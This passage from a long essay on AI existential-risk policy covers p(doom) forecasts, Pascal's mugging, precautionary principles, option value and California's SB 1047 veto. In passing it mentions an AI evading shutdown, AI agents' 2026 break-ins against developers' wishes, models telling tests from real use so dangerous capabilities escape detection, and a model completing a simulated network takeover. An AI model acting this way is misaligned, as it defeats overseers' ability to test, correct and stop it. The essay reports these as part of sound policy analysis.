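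Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of the errors are overestimates. People who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring may add to the bias. A forecaster who says 0% for an event that then happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which later forecasts can't offset, so anyone who is unsure does best to report the high end of their range.

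But this penalty applies only if the event happens. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) argues the opposite, that current scores do too little to penalise forecasters who ignore unlikely disasters. Until a catastrophe happens, someone who gives it 0% every year scores slightly better than someone who gives it 1%. After extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. An upward bias is plausible, but nobody can measure it, and a forecaster whose estimates are far too low could go unnoticed just as easily.

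Narayanan and Kapoor would choose the superforecasters if any forecasters deserve trust, because earlier research had found that trained forecasters beat specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* has since weakened that case by showing that the experts were about as accurate overall. The choice between the two groups can decide a policy. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of faster science against the dangers of new technology. It derives an annual extinction risk from each group's forecasts, and the experts' figure is 143 times the superforecasters'. Its author prefers the superforecasters' figure, but a reader who preferred the experts' might reasonably oppose speeding up science.

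### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to these forecasts as research, or as a help to companies and other private decision-makers. Someone who gives odds on a horse race doesn't have to justify them. But they argue that a government must justify its restrictions, because a liberal state may not restrict its citizens on the basis of a contested belief that they could reasonably reject. For example, a law against releasing AI models openly, for anyone to download and modify, would harm the people and companies that benefit from open models, and the government could offer them no better explanation than a forecaster's hunch. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, so their essay examines only the ways in which estimates might be too high.

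The essay's own conclusion is hard to reconcile with this standard. Narayanan and Kapoor write that policies restricting AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk), a claim they promised to argue for in a later essay. The claim compares the chance of extinction with and without restrictions, and there is no reference class or theory for that comparison either. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody is entitled to call it small, and the case against restrictions then depends entirely on who bears the burden of proof. Who should bear it is debatable, because people whom a government exposes to danger by permitting a technology did not consent to it, and they could demand a justification just as the restricted companies could.

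The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that rough probabilities are unavoidable because doing nothing is also an option that somebody has to choose. He compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned against the fatal launch of 1986 without any large statistical trials to rely on. NASA had to decide anyway. (The engineers did have damaged seals from earlier flights to examine, so their evidence was much better than anyone's evidence about extinction, though Price considers this a difference of degree.)

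Suppose a safety programme would cost $10 billion and halve the risk of a $100 trillion loss. It is worth the money if the risk is above 1 in 5,000, since ½ × 1/5,000 × $100 trillion = $10 billion. A government that weighs costs and benefits and still rejects the programme is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if it has never estimated the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government may refuse simply because it has no justification to give the public. That is a stronger objection to bans than to spending, because research funding restricts people only through the taxes that pay for it.

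Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) defends giving a probability even to an event that has never happened. He was writing before Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite him and largely agree with him on this principle. He argues against a stronger view than theirs, that a valid probability requires earlier occurrences. *Why They Disagree* (2025) also finds this view in public debates about AI. Alexander points out that people would call both a crewed trip to Pluto by 2050 and a trip to the Andromeda galaxy "very unlikely", whereas percentages can show that the Andromeda trip, which would need new physics, is less likely.

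A number also makes it easier for other people to spot a mistake. titotal imagines a man who knows little about volcanoes and, out of modesty, puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years at 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so other people can tell him that his figure is about 700 times too high, which they couldn't do if he had only said "unlikely".

Correcting a probability estimate requires a better estimate to compare it with, and for AI there isn't one. But people with very different estimates can still test each other's reasoning. Someone who says 10% and someone who says one in a million can each say what evidence would change their estimate, and by how much. An example would be an AI that evaded every attempt to shut it down for a week. If neither can name any such evidence, their numbers probably don't come from evidence.

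Alexander also argues that good forecasters' numbers are useful. If a top team gives a president a 17% chance of impeachment, an oil trader who relies on numbers like this will do better over time than one who guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this and still object to probabilities of extinction, because the team has answered many similar questions about politics, while nobody has had such practice with extinction. Alexander agrees that people should hold their probabilities about AI with less confidence, but thinks a number is still the clearest way to state a tentative opinion. Politicians may not treat the number as tentative. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for figures about a thousand times lower.

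A legislator also cannot tell from p(doom) alone how much a particular law would lower the risk, which is what the case for that law depends on. Each forecaster's number already includes a guess about what governments and companies will do to prevent the disaster. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks p(doom) into four component probabilities and reports that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody has yet collected expert estimates of them.

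Narayanan and Kapoor think policy can use forecasts of test scores and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on these. They agree with a Metaculus forecast that gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but only because the question defines parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They also want governments to address existential risk, provided the measures would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

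*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* calls for urgent research and precautions if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive. This is a less demanding forecast, about a capability rather than extinction, so it is closer to the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor accept. But there is no agreed test for when a technology has reached that point.

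### When the argument itself may be wrong

Very low estimates have a problem of their own, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain with a short formula. When a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, this is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument, and let P(X|A) mean the probability of X given A. Then

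P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose that the report's figure P(X|A) is one in a billion, that the chance of a flaw in the argument, P(not A), is one in a thousand, and that the chance of disaster if there is a flaw, P(X|not A), is one in a hundred. The formula gives 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵, or about one in 100,000. That is about 10,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the disaster happened, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion event.

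Errors in published research give some evidence of how often arguments contain flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7.

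The chance of disaster given a flaw is much harder to estimate. When Ord and colleagues set it at one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred in their illustration, the estimated risk of disaster drops to about one in a million.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid acts like dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove beyond all doubt that they are safe. There is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The formula matters only when there is some plausible mechanism for disaster, and it matters most when the claimed probability is tiny. It would hardly change an estimate of 3%. It would lower an estimate that doom is almost certain, because the argument for that estimate could be flawed, which would make survival more likely. In the AI dispute, it counts most heavily against anyone who claims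 to have shown that the risk is one in a billion.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters should allow for the possibility that their models are flawed, but they conclude that the resulting estimate will always be a guess, because no model can calculate the probability that it is wrong. They are right, since the formula can show that a tiny probability estimate is not credible but can't provide a reliable replacement.

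### The black hole case

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that the European laboratory CERN started up in 2008. Critics feared its collisions would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, by the law professor Eric Johnson (2017), recounts how the reassurances kept changing. In 1999 physicists said no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that the Large Hadron Collider might, under certain assumptions. In 2003 a CERN group answered that any black holes would evaporate almost at once. But no experiment had confirmed this kind of evaporation, and in 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it.

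A 2008 paper by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore added an argument that does not depend on evaporation. If black holes could survive and grow quickly, those made by cosmic rays in white dwarfs and neutron stars would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still observe. Black holes that grow more slowly would not consume the Earth within its natural lifetime. Ord and colleagues think this argument is much stronger than its predecessors, because several separate lines of reasoning would all have to be wrong for it to fail.

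They still did not think it was enough. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths as the price of the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If one such argument in 10,000 has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had shown that it was. (A safety report for an earlier American collider did have a flaw, which two researchers noticed only after the machine had been running for five years. The report had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would be here to observe anything else. The corrected risk was still tiny.)

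CERN's scientists mostly avoided giving a probability of disaster. Mangano mentioned odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, but his paper with Giddings said only that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". CERN's safety group turned this into "no conceivable danger", and another CERN committee called it proof. Jos Engelen, the laboratory's chief scientific officer, told the New Yorker that officials had instructions to say the probability was zero, not very small. When the astronomer Martin Rees put the risk at no more than 1 in 50 million, the CERN theorist John Ellis obtained a statement from him that he had never made an estimate. A member of Ellis's audience at CERN explained that avoiding a number helped because critics could weigh any number, however small, against the loss of the whole Earth.

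At CERN, the people who wanted to go ahead avoided probabilities, whereas in the AI dispute it is usually the people who want restrictions who quote them. In both cases, a rule that only checkable numbers may count would have helped the side that wanted to proceed.

Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, found that no lawsuit over the collider had reached a ruling on the merits. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed one in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, and CERN has immunity from legal process in its host countries. Judges can work with probabilities when they have usable ones. In 1997 the same Hawaii court weighed numerical costs and risks before refusing to stop the launch of the Cassini space probe, which carried 32.8 kilograms of plutonium. The collider has now run for years without harm, but that would be expected whether the risk was one in 100,000 or one in a billion.

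Johnson proposes that judges examine the experts and their reasoning when the numbers are no use. Judges would ask whether the people vouching for safety have careers at stake. They would prefer short arguments, because every extra step gives bias another chance to affect the result. They would also compare what experts say in defence of a project with what the same experts say elsewhere.

Legislators could examine claims about AI in the same way, whichever side makes them. Safety researchers benefit professionally if the danger is real, and AI companies benefit financially if it is small. Johnson's last test would be especially awkward for the companies. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have all mentioned a p(doom) of roughly 10% to 25% in interviews, while their companies kept building more powerful systems.

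## Does a small chance of an enormous loss justify acting?

Expected value has no built-in point below which a probability stops counting, so for any chance above zero, some loss is large enough to outweigh everything else in the decision. The listener at CERN who wanted no number published understood this. Martin Rees gave, and then disowned, an upper limit of 1 in 50 million on the chance of a disaster that would kill everyone. Multiplied by the 6.5 billion people alive at the time, that comes to 130 expected deaths. A critic who also counts people not yet born, and supposes that there could be 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) of them, gets 200 million.

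Sceptics of AI risk sometimes suspect that the whole case for acting depends on multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss. Philosophers have studied this reasoning in its own right, mostly through a thought experiment about a robbery called Pascal's mugging.

### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the problem in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) turned it into a short dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers the mathematician Blaise Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, which holds 10 livres, the mugger will bring him a multiple of that the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet, which would be a good bet at those odds. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to deliver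 20,000 livres than 100.

The mugger now claims to have magic powers that let him give Pascal any finite number of extra happy days. He asks how likely it is that he has these powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, so his expected gain is 1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion − 1 = 99 days. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and gives up his wallet.

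Pascal's earlier refusal was sensible, and he could have refused again for the same reason. If the chance that the mugger will deliver falls as fast as the promise grows, a bigger promise adds nothing to the expected gain. The mugger avoids this by asking for one probability that covers every promise before naming one. But nothing guarantees that the probability always falls fast enough, so this defence won't work against every mugger. Pascal can't blame the paradoxes of infinity either, since every number in the offer is finite.

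Philosophers' technical term for the view that Pascal should pay is "fanaticism". *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines it as the view that for any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any finite value v, there is a finite value V so large that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain.

Wilkinson illustrates it with a choice between two charities. A donor can spend $2,000 on malaria bednets, which will certainly save one life, or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that might, in the distant future, support infinitely many happy minds. Even if the research donation had only a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of bringing this about, its expected value would be higher. Wilkinson admits that this conclusion goes strongly against his own intuition.

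### Ways to refuse, and what they cost

The simplest way to refuse is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends this rule. The usual case for maximising expected value is that it pays off on average over a long series of bets. Monton objects that people live only once and don't have time for the average to assert itself, so someone who keeps accepting offers like the mugger's will almost certainly end up poor. Wilkinson replies that this may be right for choices about one's own life but is less convincing in ethics, because countless people make choices that affect the world and their gains and losses can average out. (The reply is weaker for human extinction, which nobody can make up for on a later bet.)

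A more practical problem with a threshold is that one risk can be divided into many smaller ones. Suppose a government ignores every risk below 1 in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that AI will kill a billion people. If an analyst divides this disaster into 200 equally likely scenarios, according to the month, the model and the method, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000. The government then ignores all of them, although the total risk is still 1%. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, make the same point about benefits. An even chance of ten more happy years can count as one likely outcome or as many slightly different lives, each very improbable. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who use a threshold are indifferent between any two risks below it, even if one is much smaller.

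Beckstead and Thomas suggest a revised rule, although they don't endorse it. The rule is to rank all the outcomes from worst to best, and to ignore one at the bad end only if the chance of something *at least that bad* is below the threshold. The same test applies at the good end, and ignored outcomes can still break ties. The analyst's 200 scenarios then stay in the calculation, because together they make up a 1% chance of a billion deaths. But the revised rule doesn't help when the risk is divided among decision-makers instead of scenarios. If 1,000 companies each run a separate 1 in 100,000 risk of causing the disaster, each can ignore its own share, even though together they expose everyone to a risk of about 1%.

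Another way to refuse the mugger is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. If no number of happy days can be worth more than a million times the contents of the wallet, an offer with a one in 10 quadrillion chance of success is never worth taking. But the value of doing good then depends on how close the world already is to the limit. Beckstead and Thomas point out that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could become trivial because many great things had happened long ago in remote galaxies. They find a limit on badness even harder to believe, since each further year of suffering seems no less bad than the last. A limit would also do little to settle the AI dispute unless it were low enough to make a billion deaths much less than a billion times as bad as one.

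Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is true, or at least that denying it is worse than accepting it. He gives little weight to the intuition against it, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss.

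He also uses an argument that Beckstead and Thomas present as a story. God gives a dying woman a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works with probability 0.999. Then he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the chance by only a tenth of a percent, so each looks worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, her ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

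If she was right to accept every swap, fanaticism is true. Beckstead and Thomas call nearly the same view "recklessness". If she should have stopped, then at some point no increase in the reward, however large, could make up for a very slightly lower chance of getting it. They call this view "timidity". The only other option is to say that each ticket was better than the one before it but the last was not better than the first. That means rejecting transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

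Beckstead and Thomas regard all of these positions as unpalatable and don't choose between them. Wilkinson chooses fanaticism, but it also has serious drawbacks. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, points out that nobody can be completely sure that infinite value is impossible, so fanatics should in practice spend their time looking for tiny chances of producing it. Governments could hardly work this way, and one that funded AI safety on fanatical grounds would have no principled reason to refuse anyone else who claimed to offer a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Advocates of AI safety would therefore have a weak case if it depended on fanaticism.

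### One billion lives at three probabilities

How small the chance is partly determines whether the case for acting depends on fanaticism. The table shows the expected number of deaths, at different probabilities, from a disaster that would kill one billion people.

| Chance of the disaster | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 |

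The mugger relies on probabilities far smaller than 1%. A threshold high enough to exclude a 1% chance would also exclude many of the accidents for which people buy insurance and wear seat belts. The law professor Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of excessive caution, accepts in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that it makes sense to spend money on guarding against a small chance of disaster, and gives terrorism as an example. One per cent lies between the superforecasters' and the AI experts' median estimates of the chance of extinction from AI, though nobody can check either figure. The objection that the 1% has no basis is serious, but it is about the evidence and would be just as strong if the number were 30%.

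If the probability is one in 10 billion, the expected loss is a tenth of a life, and even a committed maximiser of expected value would spend very little to prevent it. To get back to 10 million expected deaths, an advocate would have to claim that 100 quadrillion lives are at stake, more than 10 million times the present population. That means counting everyone who might live if humanity spreads and survives for a very long time. The advocate is then raising the stakes to offset the low odds, as the mugger did with Pascal, and the same objection applies in full.

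But the argument behind a figure as low as one in 10 billion may be wrong, which is the objection Ord and his colleagues raised about the collider. Anyone who dismisses concern about AI as a Pascal's mugging is claiming that the probability is tiny, and has to defend that claim like any other forecast.

The middle row is an ordinary cost-benefit problem. An expected loss of 100,000 lives would justify spending a great deal on measures that worked. It would not justify every possible measure, whereas stakes with no upper limit might.

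### The chance that a measure works

The table leaves out what matters most for a particular policy, which is how much the policy would change the probability. If N lives are at stake, and the chance of disaster is p₀ without the policy and p₁ with it, the expected number of lives saved is

N × (p₀ − p₁).

A policy can face the mugging objection even when p(doom) is high, because its expected benefit depends on how much it changes the risk. A law that lowered the risk of a billion deaths from 1% to 0.9% would save a million expected lives. One that lowered it from 1% to 0.99999999% would save a tenth of an expected life, the same as in the last row of the table, even though a 1% risk is worrying. If a law drove research towards less careful developers, p₁ would be higher than p₀ and the law would increase expected deaths. If a disaster were certain and nobody could do anything about it, there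 would be no reason to spend money on prevention.

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a new version of the mugging based on this reasoning. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He appeals to the enormous number of people who may live in the future and the tiny chance that any everyday act will affect whether they do, so he needs no magic powers. Even though the danger to humanity could be considerable, this argument would still be a bad reason to buy him the pint.

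The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* summarises a reply to this from advocates of work on existential risk, comparing such work to voting. One vote is very unlikely to decide an election, yet few people think that voters are victims of a mugging. The comparison is partly right. Suppose that all the world's safety research together lowers the risk of a billion deaths by a tenth of a percentage point, and that one researcher does a ten-thousandth of the work. On average, that researcher lowers the risk by one in 10 million, which amounts to 100 expected lives saved. The probability is small only because many people share the work, and a government deciding whether to fund the whole effort faces a much larger probability of one in 1,000.

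The comparison with voting fails if the shared effort does nothing. We know that votes decide elections, but not whether present safety research will help control systems that don't exist yet. Ng doubted in 2015 that it could. The best answer to him is a measure that works in a way people can follow. Tests before release, for instance, can reveal that a model gives useful help with weapons while there is still time to withhold it. Economists who model spending on AI risk still have to guess the size of the effect, but a guess about a known mechanism is much better grounded than a guess that an action with no known mechanism will save humanity.

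### Precaution without probabilities

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that can be applied even if nobody can estimate p₀ or p₁. These rules hold that lack of proof of a serious harm is no reason to put off preventing it. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, contains a weak version, which says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". A stronger version came from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists at Wingspread in Wisconsin. Their statement calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

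The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower version in 2006, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets out. It is based on a rule known as maximin, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin needs no probabilities, but it can be absurdly cautious. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first option, because 6 is more than 5, and it would do so even if the 15 were 99% certain. Gardiner therefore borrows conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and would apply the rule only when all of them hold:

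- Nobody can know the probabilities of the outcomes, or any estimates are extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Buying insurance is Gardiner's everyday example. A homeowner would like to keep the premium but cares far more about not losing the house.

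AI easily meets some of these conditions. Extinction is clearly unacceptable, and Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that estimates of its probability are insecure. That insecurity is one of the conditions for acting without such estimates, so their argument against relying on the estimates helps to meet it. They could still deny that the threat is realistic. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 make it more credible that a system will act against its developers' wishes, but they are far from showing that one could kill everyone.

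The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Someone with a disease that advanced AI might help cure cares a great deal about gains above the guaranteed minimum. The economist Jonathan Aldred has suggested treating the condition as met when some outcomes are too bad for any gain to compensate. Extinction might be one of them. But then any realistic chance of extinction, however small, would outweigh every benefit of AI, which is very close to fanaticism. Only the requirement that the threat be realistic would prevent this, and the threshold problem would return, because Gardiner's rule would need some way to decide how improbable a threat can be before it stops being realistic.

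Gardiner's rule also assumes that some cautious option has an acceptable worst case. Halting AI development may not be such an option. There might be a pandemic that AI could have helped to stop, or a developer with no interest in safety might carry on in secret. If each option could end in catastrophe, comparing the worst cases won't show which to choose.

### Risks on every side

Sunstein's objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle is a general form of this problem. He argues that a strong version "leads in no direction at all", not that it leads to bad policies. If people must avoid every step that might cause serious harm, they may not permit a dangerous activity, but they also may not regulate it when regulation has dangers of its own, or do nothing, since that might cause serious harm too.

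For example, a strong precautionary principle would forbid releasing a powerful AI model that might help a terrorist make a virus. It would also forbid banning the model, because a ban might delay a vaccine or leave hospitals less able to defend their computers against attackers who use a foreign model. Sunstein thinks people miss this contradiction because they look at only some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains of the same size. They also pay most attention to dangers that come easily to mind, such as murderous machines they have seen in films, and less to deaths caused by a drug's delay.

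The law professor Noah Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong principle never required eliminating all risk and doesn't ignore trade-offs. He argues that it is meant to shift the burden of proof, so that companies have to investigate the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt. This is a fair answer for chemicals, where a company can run the standard tests and pass them, but it is less satisfactory for AI, because testers can rarely prove that a model is unable to do something. If developers had to prove safety, the rule would amount to a ban until the science improved, and Sunstein's question about the downsides of a ban would return. That question would not arise if developers only had to look for specific dangers and report what they found.

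Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, from the University of Texas, describes the European Union's AI Act as an official application of the precautionary principle. The Act is closer to the Rio version than to the Wingspread one, since it allows most AI systems onto the market and places heavier duties only on those that legislators consider risky. Sunstein's objection has little force against a law that leaves room for weighing costs, though legislators may still weigh them wrongly.

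### Counting what delay would lose

A decision about a safety rule should also count the people whom a delay would harm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that advanced AI would prevent 500,000 deaths a year through better medicine, and that the rule would delay it by one year. The delay would then result in 500,000 deaths. To save more lives than that in expectation, the rule would have to lower the risk of a billion deaths by more than 0.05 percentage points. Lowering it from 1% to 0.9% would save a million expected lives and make the rule worth having, while lowering it only to 0.98% would save 200,000, too few to justify the delay.

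With a starting risk of 1 in 10,000, the one-year delay would not be worth it even if it removed the danger completely, because only 100,000 expected lives are at stake. A month of extra testing might be worth it, but it would have to remove a little over 40% of the risk to make up for the roughly 42,000 lives lost through the delay. The calculation leaves out anything people might learn during the delay, and all its inputs are invented. But it shows that someone can take a 1-in-10,000 risk seriously, accept expected-value reasoning and still oppose a long pause.

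The result changes if the disaster is extinction and the calculation includes future generations. With 100 quadrillion lives at stake, a year's delay that caused 500,000 deaths would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by just one part in 200 billion. Nobody can tell whether a law has an effect that small, or even whether it raises or lowers the risk. Advocates rely on fanaticism only if they need to count future generations, and not just people now alive, to make a policy look worthwhile.

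The same standard applies to the benefits. Cures that depend on future AI are also hypothetical, and their advocates can also inflate the stakes, for instance by claiming that every year of delay deprives the universe of quadrillions of happy lives. Bostrom's mugger, who has forgotten his gun, gets Pascal's wallet by promising him an enormous benefit.

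## Is it better to act before the evidence arrives or to wait for it?

The main reason to delay a decision is that people learn while they wait, and a count of only the lives lost to the delay leaves this out. A legislature that puts off an AI safety law for a year will know more about AI when it writes the law. But by then the models will also be more capable, and more people will depend on them.

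Bengio and colleagues call this problem the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may adopt useless or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. Their report shows how quickly evidence goes out of date. It came out in February 2026 and covered research published before December 2025. Two months after its release, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated takeover of a corporate network.

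David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a broader version of the problem in 1980. People can still control a technology while it is new, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that control gets harder because people and institutions organize themselves around the technology, and those with an interest in keeping it obstruct change.

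Collingridge's dilemma is worse than the evidence dilemma in one respect, because Collingridge thought that the power to act effectively fades while people wait for evidence. He recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure. The AI industry has done the opposite. Bengio and colleagues report that the cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027 if this continues.

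### What waiting is worth

Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. A two-period example shows when it is large enough to justify waiting.

In the first period, a government can pay 20 (in billions of dollars, say) for protection that works completely. There is a probability of 0.1 that a dangerous capability will arrive in the second period, and without protection it would do damage of 1,000. If the government waits and the capability arrives, it can still take late action, which costs 40 and prevents a fraction *e* of the damage. The expected cost of waiting is

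0.1 × (40 + (1 − *e*) × 1,000).

If late action prevents 90% of the damage, waiting costs 0.1 × (40 + 100) = 14. This is less than 20, so the government should wait. If late action prevents only 50%, waiting costs 0.1 × (40 + 500) = 54, so the government should act now. The last column of the table shows how the answer depends on the probability that the capability arrives.

| Damage that late action prevents | Expected cost of waiting | Waiting is better if the probability is below |
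|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14 | 14.3% |
| 84% | 20 | 10% |
| 50% | 54 | 3.7% |

Two people who disagree about the probability can therefore agree about what to do. If one says 5% and the other 12%, both should wait if late action prevents 90% of the damage, and both should act now if it prevents 50%. In this range, finding out how well late action works would help them more than arguing about the forecast.

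The example also shows how much the option to act late is worth. If late action were impossible, the government would pay 20 at once, because doing nothing would cost 100 in expectation. Late action that prevents 90% of the damage reduces the lowest expected cost to 14, so the option is worth 6. Late action that prevents only 50% is worth nothing here, because the government would still do better to act now.

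Irreversible harm removes this option. Nobody can bring back people killed in a pandemic, or recall a model once others have downloaded its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In such cases *e* may be close to zero however fast the government responds.

An irreversible rule removes a different option, the option to end protection that turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose that, if the capability never arrives, early protection will block useful products worth 30 in the second period. A government that can repeal the protection avoids this loss, so early action still costs 20. If repeal is politically impossible, the expected cost of early action rises to 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 47. Waiting is then better if late action prevents more than 57% of the damage, compared with a threshold of 84% when repeal is possible. A law that expires on a fixed date unless legislators renew it largely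 preserves the option to end protection, although companies may already have given up on products by then.

The example assumes that the government always notices when the capability arrives, which makes waiting look better than it often is. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If the government misses the capability half the time and the full damage then follows, waiting costs 0.1 × (½ × 140 + ½ × 1,000) = 57, even though late action would have prevented 90% of the damage.

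Legislation also takes time. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes a hypothetical scenario in which passing a law takes another 24 months after a model crosses a dangerous threshold. In that time, METR's time horizon would grow about elevenfold if it doubled every seven months, and 64-fold if it doubled every four months.

### The veto of SB 1047

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, faced this choice in September 2024, when the legislature sent him SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan and, before training began, to make sure they could shut the model down completely (a requirement quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*). From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked their compliance every year. Transformer points out that the bill let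 companies choose their own safety commitments but made those commitments binding.

Newsom vetoed the bill, though in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) he agreed with its author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. It would also impose strict standards on large models even when people used them for basic tasks. He wrote that any solution should be informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". By then he had signed more than a dozen bills in 30 days on specific, known risks.

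State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied in a California State Senate press release that Newsom was criticising it both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also rejected the suggestion that the bill had no basis in evidence. Newsom's two criticisms are compatible, because a law can burden harmless models and miss dangerous ones. His demand for evidence is harder to assess because he never explained what evidence would be enough. An analysis of the trajectory of AI would presumably extend measured trends, as METR does. Such trends already suggested that models would become more capable, but they could not establish that those models would cause a catastrophe.

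Transformer objects that the most convincing evidence of a catastrophic risk would be a catastrophe, which nobody should want. This is a good reason to accept evidence from tests and trends, but it doesn't show how strong that evidence has to be. The same argument could support a law against any imaginable disaster.

### Marginal risk

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies, argues in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should depart from existing law only once they understand how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. He complains that discussion of these risks is "still very much based on research questions and hypotheticals". Fortune (2024) reported that he told a conference, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias", and said that people like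 him should have a voice in the debate but not drive it.

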